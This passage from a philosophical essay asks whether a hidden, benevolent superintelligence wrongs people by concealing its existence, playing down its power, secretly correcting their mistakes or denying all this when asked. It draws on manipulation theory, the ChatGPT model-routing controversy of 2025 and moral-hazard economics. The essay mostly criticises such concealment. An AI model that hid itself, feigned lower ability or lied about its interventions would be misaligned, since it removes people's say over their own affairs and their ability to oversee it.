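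The figure of 13 per cent is weaker evidence of a bias than it looks, because it represents only three students out of 24 and the reality on offer was worse than their simulated life. A person can value truth and still prefer a pleasant simulation to a miserable reality. The 59 per cent who would stay when De Brigard told them only that real life was very different are better evidence. But leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone they knew, and Smith's experiments suggested that this makes the bias look bigger than it is.

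Weijers tried to design a scenario that would remove such distractions. Readers judge what would be best for a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there. Boris is used to both lives, so neither is obviously the status quo. A small majority chose the machine for him. Weijers concluded that this scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the theory that only experiences matter.

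In an earlier version from 2011, Weijers said that Boris still made autonomous decisions inside the machine, and 75 of 124 students, about 60 per cent, thought he should connect. In the later version, Boris only felt as though he made them, and 55 per cent thought he should connect. The two groups answered in different years, so the five-point gap means little, but the results show no sign that students cared very much whether his decisions were real.

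The reasons people gave also complicate the results. About a third of the students who chose reality in Weijers's test of Nozick's scenario seemed to reject part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Others cited responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had told readers to set these aside. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality had trouble imagining the case as described, compared with 39 per cent of the non-philosophers who did.

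Hindriks and Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill that gave people pleasant experiences, and the share who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. Some people who refused the machine may therefore have disliked the tank and electrodes more than the loss of truth. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that somebody who takes the pill still sees the world as it is. She gives up feelings that suit her circumstances without having to believe anything false about them.

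Rowland's comparison is in one way closer to life under a hidden superintelligence, because it tests whether deception is a loss even when people are just as happy. But he didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. Since choosing reality meant giving up no happiness, anyone who even slightly suspected that reality might matter had a reason to choose it. His result therefore doesn't measure how much happiness people would give up for the truth.

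### From what people want to what is good for them

Even a unanimous preference for reality wouldn't prove that contact with reality is good in itself. Most people want money, but it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't want it is making a mistake. Defenders of Nozick's argument have a stronger case if they say that the value of reality best explains why so many people prefer it. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) argues that status quo bias is a better explanation, because the preference shrinks or disappears when researchers reduce that bias. *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018) reports that hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, take such findings to show that Nozick's argument fails.

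The argument's failure would not show that truth is worthless, because a preference for the machine is no better as proof than a preference for reality. Nozick said that connection with reality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it is important. Someone who holds this view will think the students who stayed in the machine were mistaken, or had good reasons that outweighed the value of truth.

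People's preferences matter more directly if having one's desires fulfilled is part of living well. In *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, Fehige and Wessels point out that people can want, for its own sake, not to have false beliefs. If someone deceives them, the false belief is then part of the harm, not just a possible cause of it. On this view, a superintelligence would harm people who have this desire by hiding from them, even if they live happily and never find out. It wouldn't harm other people in this way, and surveys could help show how many people have the desire.

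None of these surveys asked about a real world secretly managed by a superintelligence. They also described the situation to people before asking them to choose, and a hidden superintelligence withholds that information. De Brigard's students chose to stay in the machine after hearing what it was, and would have forgotten it only after deciding. If most people would make the same choice about a hidden protector, that is a reason to tell them about it and let them choose.

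### The town's vote and the town's lesson

Suppose the town's engineers do their best, but the surveys of their day can't detect the weakness in the rock. The townspeople argue about costs and vote for the site. Killmister might say they were mistaken about what they were choosing, but nobody misled them. The superintelligence knew about the rock and said nothing. If it had no wish for them to choose that site, it was like the lazy doctor, who did wrong but didn't take over her patient's decision. By Taylor's standard, the vote was the town's own.

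When the machine secretly strengthens the rock, the town's belief that the dam is safe becomes true. But the townspeople would have believed this even if the machine had done nothing. Nozick thought that knowledge requires a belief that tracks the facts, and theirs doesn't. They also still believe, falsely, that this kind of rock can hold a dam.

The effect on engineering can be large. Suppose a province builds 100 dams, 40 of them on this kind of rock. Without help, ten of the 40 would fail within fifty years, compared with one of the other 60. The superintelligence prevents all eleven failures. The engineers' records then show no failures on either kind of rock, so they conclude that the kind of rock makes no difference. Their reasoning is sound, but the superintelligence has removed the evidence they needed.

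The first town's ignorance of the weak rock had a natural cause, but the next town to choose that rock would have learned of the danger from the province's records if the machine hadn't intervened. By Jovchevski's test, much depends on what the machine intended. It presumably wanted only to save lives, and foresaw the false lesson without wanting it. But if it is following a hidden-hand design, it does want people to believe that they manage alone, and the false lesson helps sustain that belief.

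Secret protection by a superintelligence would teach careless people worse habits than careful people. The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who stifles his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of passengers. Clifford thought the shipowner was guilty even if the ship arrived safely. If a superintelligence secretly kept every such ship afloat, the shipowner would learn that stifling his doubts saves money.

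A machine could correct the lesson about the rock without revealing itself, perhaps by arranging for a geologist to find the right sample. The province would then build better dams. But the machine would be choosing which truths people discovered and when, as the staff choose what the ruler hears. If it left all 100 dams alone, eleven would break, and the engineers could find out about the rock for themselves.

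## Whether concealment is manipulation or a form of override

A superintelligence that arranges for a geologist to find the right rock sample gives her only true beliefs about rock. Some philosophers would still say it manipulates her, because it steers her research without her noticing. Others think people can manipulate each other openly, and that hiding an influence doesn't always make it manipulative. The dispute matters most for a hidden superintelligence that never changes an outcome, because concealment is the only possible objection to it.

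### Influence that nobody notices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports a test for manipulation that the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed in 1980. The test is whether an interference is deceptive, and whether it is contrary to the "putative will" of the people subject to it (roughly, what one would presume they want). In 1981 Alan Ware put more weight on what the target knows, describing manipulation as influence that the target doesn't know about or doesn't understand. Alan Strudler suggested in 2005 that changing someone's behaviour counts as manipulation if it is done through a chain of events that works only because she is unaware of it. This is uncomfortably close to the usual argument for a hidden protector, which is that people will go on inspecting their dams only if they don't know that anything would save them.

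Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Such manipulation may cost her money, but they think the deeper harm is to her autonomy. An influence counts as hidden only if she is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it, even if she tried to work out what was affecting her. The influence of a superintelligence that hides better than people can search would easily meet that condition.

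On this account, influence can be manipulative even when it is kind and the information is accurate. Suppose you have told your friends that you want to drink less, and they secretly fill your news feed with true articles about what alcohol does to the liver. You drink less, as you wanted to. They have still manipulated you, because you think you came across the articles by chance and had no chance to judge their plan. The planted rock sample is manipulative for the same reason.

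Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield think that a manipulator mainly hides the intention behind the influence. Othello knows that Iago is giving him advice, but he takes it for a friend's. This account of concealment also covers a superintelligence that everybody knows is an adviser on crops. If it recommends a crop that needs little water because it wants to keep the town from building a dam, the farmers know that it is influencing them but not what it is trying to achieve.

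These accounts help explain why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy. Running your own life may involve reflecting critically on what moves you, and you cannot reflect on an influence you never notice.

### Manipulation in plain sight

Critics reply that much manipulation is obvious to the person being manipulated. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* collects several examples. In one by Anne Barnhill, a father who thinks New York is dangerous spends a weekend telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, by Moti Gorin, an employee is competing for a promotion with a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, and makes no secret of his reasons. She relapses and he gets the promotion.

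In Krstić and Saville's example from the Second World War, Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to any African American soldier who defected. The black soldiers knew this was a trick, and the Japanese knew that they knew. But the white soldiers couldn't be sure of it, and the resulting distrust led the army to withdraw the black units. Krstić and Saville think the propagandists manipulated the Americans without deceiving them.

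A defender of the covert accounts can say that open pressure is never manipulation. If the daughter could have resisted the guilt, she made up her own mind, perhaps for a bad reason, and if she couldn't, her father coerced her. Klenk admits that hiddenness neatly separates manipulation from these other kinds of influence, and he calls the problem of separating them some other way the "demarcation dilemma". But he objects that if manipulation has to be successfully hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. An astronomer who stumbled on a hidden superintelligence would end its manipulation of her, even though it had done nothing differently. Klenk thinks that whether someone is acting manipulatively should depend on what he does, not on the other person's luck. He also worries that governments would respond to such a definition by teaching the public to spot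 manipulation instead of restraining the manipulators. Such lessons would be useless against a superintelligence.

The open cases also matter for declared restraint. A superintelligence that had announced its existence, powers and limits could still tell the town every morning how many children would drown if the dam broke, and it might get the site it wanted without hiding anything.

### Mistakes and indifference

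Robert Noggle has looked for a feature that the hidden and the open cases share. In 1996 he described manipulation as trying to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of their ideals. A false belief falls short, for example, as does an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. In a 2025 book he argues that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery gives the target a faulty state of mind, while pressure makes her act against her better judgement, as the recovering alcoholic presumably does when she takes the drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves it open whether pressure always works in this way.

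Klenk looks at the manipulator's attitude instead. On his account, someone acts manipulatively if two conditions hold:

1. He aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method.
2. He doesn't care whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The father wants his daughter to stay at home. He may believe that she has good reasons to stay, but he chooses guilt because it works, and he would have chosen it even if it showed her none of those reasons. Klenk says the same about parents of small children and about officials who steer citizens towards healthier choices by rearranging the options. They care about the other person's good, but not about whether that person understands it. He suspects that this kind of manipulation is often permissible, especially with young children. Klenk explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*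 that he now writes of "indifference" because his original word, "carelessness", made manipulators sound lazy. The new word suits a superintelligence better, since it might plan its concealment for a century and still be indifferent in his sense.

Massimo Renzo's account, also from 2025, fits the hidden protector especially well. He thinks a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. A town that inspects its dam because it believes nobody else will prevent a flood is acting sensibly. But if a superintelligence would prevent any flood, and hides so that the inspections continue, the town is acting on a reason that doesn't exist.

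### Four acts of concealment

To compare the accounts, suppose the superintelligence follows a hidden-hand design, so it wants people to keep believing they manage alone. It might conceal its existence or a correction, play down its power, or deny any of these when asked.

Hiding its existence is the hardest of these to classify, because manipulation is a kind of influence and it isn't obvious that a silent machine influences anyone. The town surveys its rock and votes just as it would if the machine didn't exist. The silence makes a difference only by comparison with a situation in which the machine had introduced itself and the town might have asked it about the rock. We don't usually say that a stranger on a train has influenced your choice of book by not recommending one. Noggle's account raises the same difficulty, because people who thought themselves the cleverest creatures on Earth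 were right before anyone built the machine, and the machine has only left that belief uncorrected since it became false.

A machine that must act to stay hidden loses this defence. If it diverts a research programme that would have detected it, or erases people's memories of having built it, it changes what they think and do without their knowing why. On Klenk's account, even the silent machine may be acting manipulatively. It wants people to believe something false, and it stays silent because silence achieves this. Because the belief is false, the machine can hardly be trying to show them reasons for it. A machine that kept quiet without any view about what people should think or do would not meet his definition, but it wouldn't be following a hidden-hand design.

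A machine that plays down its power is a clearer case, because people already deal with it and judge it by what they see. If it advises farmers on crops and deliberately makes an amateur's mistakes about geology, those mistakes are false evidence of its ability. People use that evidence to decide how closely to watch it, what to ask it for and whether to build a bigger one.

A concealed correction takes effect after the decision it corrects. The town has already voted when the machine strengthens the rock, so the machine hasn't manipulated the vote. The standing dam does influence the next town, which takes it as proof that such rock is safe. Philosophers often distinguish between manipulating a person and manipulating her situation. Joel Rudinow's example is a man who pretends to be suicidal to get into a psychiatric ward. He fools a police officer, who asks the hospital to admit him. The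 psychiatrist isn't fooled, but her hospital's rules force her to let him in, so the man has tampered only with her options and not with her beliefs.

Changing someone's situation, as the machine does when it strengthens a dam, can be a way of manipulating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Iago does this when he drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious. Strengthening the dam is similar if the machine relies on it to keep people believing that they manage alone. The comparison fails if the machine only wanted to save lives and would have been glad for people to learn the truth about the rock in some other way.

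Denial is the easiest case to judge. Suppose a resident asks whether anything is protecting the town, the machine says no through whatever voice it is using, and she votes believing that nothing is. Every account treats this as manipulation, though Goodin's allows an exception for people who would want such an answer. Volunteers who have agreed in advance to an authorised deception fit that exception, and a population that had voted for one might too.

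| | Goodin: deceptive and against people's presumed will | Ware, and Susser and colleagues: hidden influence on decisions | Noggle: induces a mistake | Klenk: indifferent to revealing reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hiding its existence** | Only if silence can deceive and people would want to know | Not by silence alone, but yes if it steers people away from finding out | Not if it only leaves an old belief uncorrected | Yes |
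| **Playing down its power** | Yes, if people would want to know | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Hiding a correction** | Yes, if it means the result to mislead and people would want to know | Not for the decision already taken, but yes for later ones that rely on the result | Yes, if it means the result to mislead | Yes, if it wants people to draw the false conclusion |
| **Denying any of these when asked** | Yes, unless people would want the denial | Yes | Yes | Yes |

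Only Goodin's column includes people's own wishes, and it is the hardest to fill in. Judging by the surveys about experience machines, people's answers about whether they want to know would change with the wording of the question.

Shlomo Cohen would probably object to a table of this kind. In a 2025 book he argues that no definition of manipulation covers every case, and that an influence is more manipulative the more it resembles operating a person like a machine. The relevant features include intruding into someone's mind, exploiting her psychological weaknesses, not being transparent, having effects she doesn't want, and departing from what she would expect in the circumstances. Planting an idea in an engineer's dream has nearly all of these features, while strengthening a rock has perhaps two, because it is secret and unexpected.

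### Manipulation for people's own good

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. A common view is that manipulation always counts against an action but that a strong enough reason can outweigh it. Marcia Baron adds that in some cases, such as a feint in sport, it doesn't count against the action at all. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because so much of it just makes social life easier, as when someone tactfully calms another person's insecurities.

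A defender of hiding could therefore accept most of the verdicts in the table and argue that the benefits justify hiding anyway. The best parallel may be a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away. He seems to support her autonomy, because he helps her keep to her own decision. Similarly, a hidden machine might claim that deceiving people about one thing keeps them in charge of everything else.

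Renzo doesn't think good intentions remove the objection to manipulation. Someone who manipulates you into reaching your own goal is still imposing the end of reaching it on you, and isn't treating you as a person who may choose whether and how to pursue it. The woman had at least made a decision that her friend could support, whereas the machine's people have never decided that they would rather not know.

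Even if the friend did the right thing, it would have been better to find an honest way to do it. People often can't think of one in time. A superintelligence has much less excuse, because it can foresee the problem years ahead and explain things better than anyone. To justify concealment, it would have to show that no honest approach would keep people careful and independent, which would require evidence about how they behave.

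Baron instead treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess, a tendency to influence other people too much or in the wrong ways. The opposite vice is failing to speak up when one should, for instance by letting a drunken guest drive home. A hidden superintelligence could have both vices if it interfered for decades with anyone who came close to detecting it but never warned anyone about the unsound rock.

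### The choice that hiding removes

Joseph Raz distinguished manipulation from coercion by saying that manipulation leaves a person's options alone and perverts the way she decides between them. A hidden machine may do the reverse. The town's debates can be as careful as ever, but the town can't choose to do anything about the machine. This suggests an argument that concealment is an override in its own right, whether or not it is also manipulation:

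1. If people knew about the protector, they could decide whether to resist it, bargain with it or ask to live outside its protection.
2. Some of them would decide to do one of these things, and their decision would change the arrangement they live under.
3. By hiding, the machine makes sure that they never take that decision, so the arrangement it prefers continues.
4. An agent overrides people when it replaces what their decision would have settled with what it prefers.
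5. The machine therefore overrides people by hiding, even if it never touches a rock or a vote.

An opponent can answer that a superintelligence can't overrule a choice that nobody knew about. When it cancels a vote, it sets aside a conclusion that people reached after weighing the matter. Nobody in the town has ever reached a conclusion about the protector, so it has set nothing aside, and every decision the town has made still stands. The philosopher Sarah Buss similarly argues that people who are manipulated or deceived still make their own choices, so manipulation and deception damage autonomy less than most philosophers suppose. The argument that concealment is a form of override would also prove too much if it counted every lost opportunity as an override. A shopkeeper who would have sold her business for a fair price, but never mentioned it, hasn't overruled the customer who would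 have bought it.

The customer, though, had no claim to be told. Suppose instead that an election official expects a woman to vote against a new road, so he never sends her the ballot paper, and she doesn't hear about the election until the road is built. He has taken from her a decision that was hers to make, even though she cast no vote for him to overrule. If her vote would have tipped the result, he has also replaced the outcome she would have chosen with the one he wanted.

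The argument therefore also needs the premise that the matter was for people to decide. Sophie Gibert has defended a general view of this sort, on which manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. Her critics ask for evidence that such a right exists in each case. The right is easier to support here than in most cases, because international law already recognizes the right of peoples to determine their political status, and few questions are more political than who has the power to overrule everybody. The reasons for that right don't seem to depend on whether the ruler is human.

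The second premise is still open to doubt. If everybody would have accepted the protector on exactly its present terms, their decision would have matched the machine's preference, so the machine has replaced nothing. They have lost their say over the arrangement but still get the result they would have chosen. Only the machine can know which case it is in. If it hides because it expects a refusal, it knows that it is replacing their decision. Asimov's Machines come close to this when they conceal changes that people might fight.

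How much people lose through concealment also depends on how benevolent the machine is. If Sparrow is right that people couldn't stop a superintelligence, they can't resist it by force, and they can bargain or leave only if it lets them. A tyrannical machine would ignore their objections, so its concealment deprives them of little beyond the chance to complain. A benevolent machine might well have listened, changed its terms or left a region alone, so its concealment takes away something close to a veto. The more confident its defenders are that it respects people's wishes, the harder it is for them to claim that people lose nothing when they can't express those wishes.

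### Which kinds of concealment are overrides

The argument applies most fully to a machine that hides its existence. If people know about the machine but not the extent of its power, they can still bargain with it, but on a false premise. A town that thinks it is dealing with a crop adviser might give it control of the reservoirs without asking for any safeguards. The town has made a decision and the machine has let it stand, so "manipulation" seems more accurate than "override".

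How much a single hidden correction takes away from people depends largely on what they have already agreed to. If they know that the machine sometimes strengthens dams without saying which ones, they have had the chance to reject the whole practice, so not being told about their own dam takes very little away from them. People who don't know about the practice never had that chance.

The reply that nobody knew of the choice is weakest when the machine falsely denies that it is protecting the town. Someone who asks already suspects that there may be something to decide. She has taken the first step towards deciding it, and a false answer stops her.

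The argument applies even to a machine that hides and never acts. The machine prefers that people manage without its help, and hiding keeps them from asking for that help or objecting if it refuses.

### When ChatGPT changed models

A small commercial case from 2025 shows what happens when people discover that somebody has been making a protective substitution for them. Subscribers to OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, could choose among several models, and some were strongly attached to an older one, GPT-4o. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, posted on 2 September 2025, OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which the system detected signs of acute distress, to a slower "reasoning" model, whichever model the person had selected.

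Later that month, users noticed that ChatGPT was switching their conversations to a different model. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that ChatGPT didn't notify them when it switched. One user's technical analysis suggested that harmless emotional or personal messages often triggered the switch, as did questions about the model's own persona or awareness. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* described anger among paying customers who wanted to stay with the model they had picked.

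Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, he said the system could switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". He said it switched one message at a time, and that users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT.

OpenAI had therefore announced a policy, though in terms that led some people to expect a narrower one. It concealed individual switches only by not mentioning them, and it said that ChatGPT would answer truthfully when asked about them. By the standard of Susser and colleagues, whether the influence was hidden depends on the user. Someone who had read the September post could easily find out by asking, but other users had no reason to ask and might have thought a colder reply came from the older model.

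OpenAI overrode these users when its router replaced the model they had chosen with one OpenAI chose, and we can show this without the argument from the removed choice. By not notifying users, OpenAI also took away their decision about whether to rephrase the message, complain or cancel the subscription. Many users objected once they found out, so it would have been wrong to presume that they all agreed. OpenAI may still have been right about the benefit to people in distress. That benefit is a reason for the switch, but it is much less clear that it was a reason for not displaying a notice.

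According to CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions*, OpenAI began sending the sensitive parts of conversations to a faster model, GPT-5 Instant, in early October, and repeated that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that the company updated its default model on 3 October with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, and that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent, by OpenAI's own figures.

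The Decoder reported that users who had selected an older model later received replies marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini". They could see the substitution from the label without having to ask, but they still didn't get an answer from the model they had chosen. They kept complaining that the router reacted to trivial things, such as grumbling about work or a violent scene in a game of Dungeons & Dragons, and some asked why ChatGPT had a model selector at all.

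## How knowing about a protector changes what people do

The case for hiding depends on a prediction that people who expect a superintelligence to rescue them will take less care of themselves. Economists call this moral hazard and have studied it in charity, flood defence and banking. Like a benevolent superintelligence, the rescuers they study want people to believe that no help is coming, but usually help when disaster strikes.

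### The Samaritan who can't refuse

The economist James Buchanan described the problem in "The Samaritan's Dilemma" (1975). As an article on ProMarket explains, his Samaritan gives money to a poor man hoping he will start working, but he takes the money and doesn't work. Buchanan thinks the man would look after himself if she stopped giving, but she would first have to watch him go hungry. So she keeps giving, and he has no reason to start working.

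Buchanan assumed that the Samaritan gets no pleasure from giving or from seeing the man better off. If she did, the pleasure might outweigh her disappointment. She would then face no dilemma and would happily support him forever, but he would be just as dependent. To get out of this situation, she needs what Buchanan called strategic courage, the willingness to accept the pain of refusing now for a better result later. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* adds altruism to his model and finds that the more altruistic Samaritans are, the less likely they are to show this courage.

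That is a problem for a benevolent superintelligence, because the kinder it is, the harder it will find refusing. People who know it is kind can work this out.

Buchanan thought people had become too "soft" to refuse help to others. He recommended an ethic of responsibility, under which the Samaritan helps only those who make an effort, even when refusing the others hurts her. According to an Econlib article, the economists Liran Einav and Amy Finkelstein apply the Samaritan's dilemma to precautions. Helping people whose risky decisions went wrong teaches everyone else that precautions are unnecessary, but refusing to help leaves the careless to suffer.

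### Houses on the flood plain

A patient superintelligence can weigh one town's suffering against centuries of carelessness, but *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that patience and foresight aren't enough to escape the dilemma. In one of its examples, the government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. If people were sure the government would never build dams and levees there, they would live somewhere else. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the expense, and people know the government will see it that way. So they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams.

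Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that was best at the outset is no longer best once people have made their decisions. In a two-period model, let x₁ be what people do in the first period and π₂ the government's policy in the second. By the second period, the government can't change x₁, so it considers only the effects of π₂ from then on. But people chose x₁ partly by guessing π₂. A government that could fix π₂ at the start would also count the policy's effect on social welfare through x₁, which is the change in x₁ caused by a change in π₂, multiplied by the total effect of x₁ on social welfare. Both approaches give the same policy only if this extra term is zero, for instance because people ignore what they expect the government to do.

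Kydland and Prescott assume that everybody agrees on the goals and that the government knows exactly what each policy will do. They also say the government isn't short-sighted, because it considers the whole future every time it decides. But it has no way to make its later self honour the earlier plan. A superintelligence with perfect knowledge and intentions could still face the same problem after every flood.

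The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that when policymakers announce they won't bail out flood victims, the public learns to discount this as "cheap talk", because it has seen them provide bailouts after earlier floods. The paper also argues for flexibility, because a river that seldom floods may destroy the homes of people who took no foolish risk, and a rule against all bailouts would deny them help too.

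A law against building on the flood plain would solve the problem without anyone having to refuse help. A superintelligence could likewise forbid towns from building dams on bad rock, but it would then be openly overriding the towns' decisions so that it would not have to rescue them.

### When care is worth its cost

Suppose a town has to decide whether to inspect its dam. An inspection costs £2 million, and losing the dam would cost £10 million. The chance of losing it is 50 per cent without an inspection and 10 per cent with one. If nobody will rescue the town, inspecting costs £3 million on average (£2 million for the inspection plus a 10 per cent chance of losing £10 million). Not inspecting costs £5 million on average, so the town should inspect.

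Now suppose the town thinks there is a probability q that a superintelligence will prevent the loss. The average costs become:

- with an inspection, 2 + (1 − q);
- without an inspection, 5(1 − q).

Inspecting is cheaper for the town when q, the probability of rescue it expects, is below one half. At 40 per cent, inspecting costs 2.6 and not inspecting costs 3. At 60 per cent, inspecting costs 2.4 and not inspecting costs 2, so the town saves money by not inspecting. A town that dislikes risk would keep inspecting at probabilities somewhat above one half, but not if it were certain of rescue.

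The table shows what would happen to 1,000 such towns under different policies.

| What the superintelligence does | Do the towns inspect? | Dams that would fail without help | Dams that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never rescues, and the towns believe this | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| Says it never will but always does, and the towns see through it | No | 500 | 0 |
| Always rescues in secret | Yes, at first | 100 | 0 |
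| Announces a 40% chance of rescue and keeps to it | Yes | 100 | 60 |
| Announces that it rescues only towns that inspect, and keeps to it | Yes | 100 | 0 |

A defender of secrecy can point to the difference between the third and fourth policies. Both keep the towns careful, but the honest lottery lets 60 dams fail that the secret rescuer would have saved. The fifth policy does as well as secrecy without deceiving anyone. It resembles Buchanan's ethic of responsibility. Insurers would often like to offer something similar, but unlike a superintelligence, they can't easily see how careful their customers are.

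Under the second policy, nobody inspects anything, no dam fails, and every town saves 2. If rescues cost the superintelligence nothing, this policy has the lowest total cost in the table. Economists worry about moral hazard largely because someone has to pay for the rescues. If each rescue cost 10, the total cost would average 5 for a careless town and only 3 for a careful one. But a superintelligence might be able to strengthen a dam at almost no cost.

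So someone who wants the machine to hide because people would otherwise stop inspecting their dams must also say why that would be bad. The machine might break down or leave, and by then nobody would know how to inspect a dam. Or people might lose the habit of learning, as Stuart Russell fears, and with it any real part in running their world. *Free to Optimize* gives the example of children whose parents put a hundred million dollars in trust for them. They can still do plenty of things, but they don't need to do much. Yudkowsky adds that not every child who gets too much help turns out weak. These are better reasons to worry than the waste of money, but they concern people's abilities over a lifetime or several generations, while most of the evidence on rescue concerns banks over a few years.

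### What a secret rescuer teaches

Under the third policy, the towns stay careful because the machine hides that it would rescue them if they weren't. Each town spends 2 to avert a danger that the machine has already removed.

It would be hard to keep towns wrong about their risk for long. Some will skip their inspections anyway because they are poor or badly run, and nothing will happen to them. Their neighbours can notice this without suspecting that anyone is protecting them. Suppose the machine secretly prevents a share q of all failures, whether or not the town has inspected. In the public records, uninspected dams will fail with probability 0.5(1 − q) and inspected ones with probability 0.1(1 − q). A town that relies on these records will do the same calculation as a town that knows about the machine, and will also stop inspecting when q reaches one half, but its reason will be that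 dams are safer than people used to think.

In the long run, then, hiding doesn't let the machine rescue many more people without making them careless. To keep people careful, it could let more of the careless towns lose their dams, but that would be something like the fifth policy, unannounced. It could also invent disasters in distant valleys, but that would require far more deception than staying silent.

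Yudkowsky's example of a failed pretence is the Federal Reserve under Greenspan and Bernanke, whose rescues investors could see. A superintelligence could disguise its rescues as luck, but people who are lucky that often will come to count on it.

### Constructive ambiguity

Central banks have tried another approach, which is to leave everyone unsure which banks they will rescue. A central bank acts as lender of last resort when it lends to a troubled bank that can't borrow elsewhere. Freixas (1999), in *Optimal Bail-Out, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity*, describes how central banks rescue some banks but don't announce their policy in advance. Central banks call this constructive or creative ambiguity, and they argue that banks would take bigger risks if they knew exactly when to expect help.

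Freixas objects that this argument conflicts with the usual assumption in economics that people form sensible expectations. Banks can look at what has happened to other banks. He cites Goodhart and Schoenmaker's study of 104 failing banks around the world, of which the authorities rescued 73 and liquidated 31. A banker who knew those figures could expect rescue about 70 per cent of the time without any announcement. Walter Bagehot, the Victorian writer on banking, thought the lender should announce its policy.

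Freixas then looks for a better justification of ambiguity by comparing the costs and benefits of rescue. If the central bank can't commit to a policy, it will decide each case on its merits, and banks will arrange their finances to gain as much as possible from a rescue. If it can commit, the best policy depends on the bank. It should always rescue a bank whose failure would do too much damage, which is the "too big to fail" policy. In other cases it should follow a mixed strategy, rescuing eligible banks with a certain probability and letting the others fail. In his model, this does better than refusing to rescue anyone. *A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity* also recommends commitment to a mixed strategy, because a threat never to rescue is too costly to be credible and a promise always to rescue causes moral hazard.

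In these models, banks stay careful because they don't know which of them will get help, so the central bank doesn't have to be vague about its policy. A superintelligence could therefore publish the 40 per cent figure and draw lots for each town. It would have to keep each result secret until the danger had passed, because towns that knew they would be protected would stop inspecting. Publishing the policy but not the results is a form of second-order publicity.

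The lottery works only if the machine can't go back on it. Of every 100 inspected dams that are about to fail, the machine will have to let 60 go, with people living below them. A kind machine will want to draw again, and if the towns expect it to, they will expect rescue every time and stop inspecting. Good intentions can't prevent a second draw because they are the reason for it, so the machine needs some way to make itself unable to help after a losing draw.

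Rescuing only towns that inspect their dams also takes firmness, but the machine would have to refuse far less often, and it would never have to abandon a town that had done everything right. But when a careless town's dam was about to break, the people below would include children who had no say in the inspections, and a benevolent machine might well decide to rescue them anyway.

The machine could avoid most of this cruelty by rescuing the people but not the dam. In the example, an inspection costs 2 and lowers the chance of losing the dam by 40 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the town stands to lose more than 5. If the dam and the fields alone are worth more than that, the machine can announce that it will always get everybody out of the valley in time and will always let the dam break. The town will keep inspecting, and the machine won't have to let anyone drown to keep its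 word. This will not work for a disaster that leaves nobody to bear the remaining loss. A nuclear war that ended civilisation would be too big to fail in Freixas's sense, and people would be right not to believe a machine that said it might allow one.

### What German banks did

Measuring moral hazard is difficult because a bank in trouble may have been reckless or just unlucky. *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) separates the two using German data from 1995 to 2006. Regional politics affected whether the authorities would rescue a bank but didn't directly affect how much risk the bank took. Dam and Koetter used this to estimate how likely each bank was to be rescued if it got into trouble, including banks that never did. They then tested whether banks that were more likely to be rescued got into trouble more often.

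When the expected chance of rescue rose by two standard deviations, roughly the difference between a bank with poor prospects of rescue and one with good prospects, the probability of distress rose from 6.6 to 9.4 per cent. This increase of more than 40 per cent supports the prediction that people take more risks when they expect a rescue. But more than 90 per cent of the banks with good prospects of rescue still stayed out of trouble, so they took less care but did not stop taking care.

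*Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2011), an earlier version of the study, covers 3,517 banks and gives slightly different estimates. In an average year about 8 per cent of the banks were in distress. The authorities gave capital to 6.1 per cent of all the banks and merged the remaining distressed banks, 1.9 per cent, into healthier ones, so a bank in distress had about a three in four chance of support. This is well above the one in two chance at which the imaginary town stops inspecting. Real bankers seem to have more to lose than the town, perhaps because a rescue doesn't always save their jobs or reputations.

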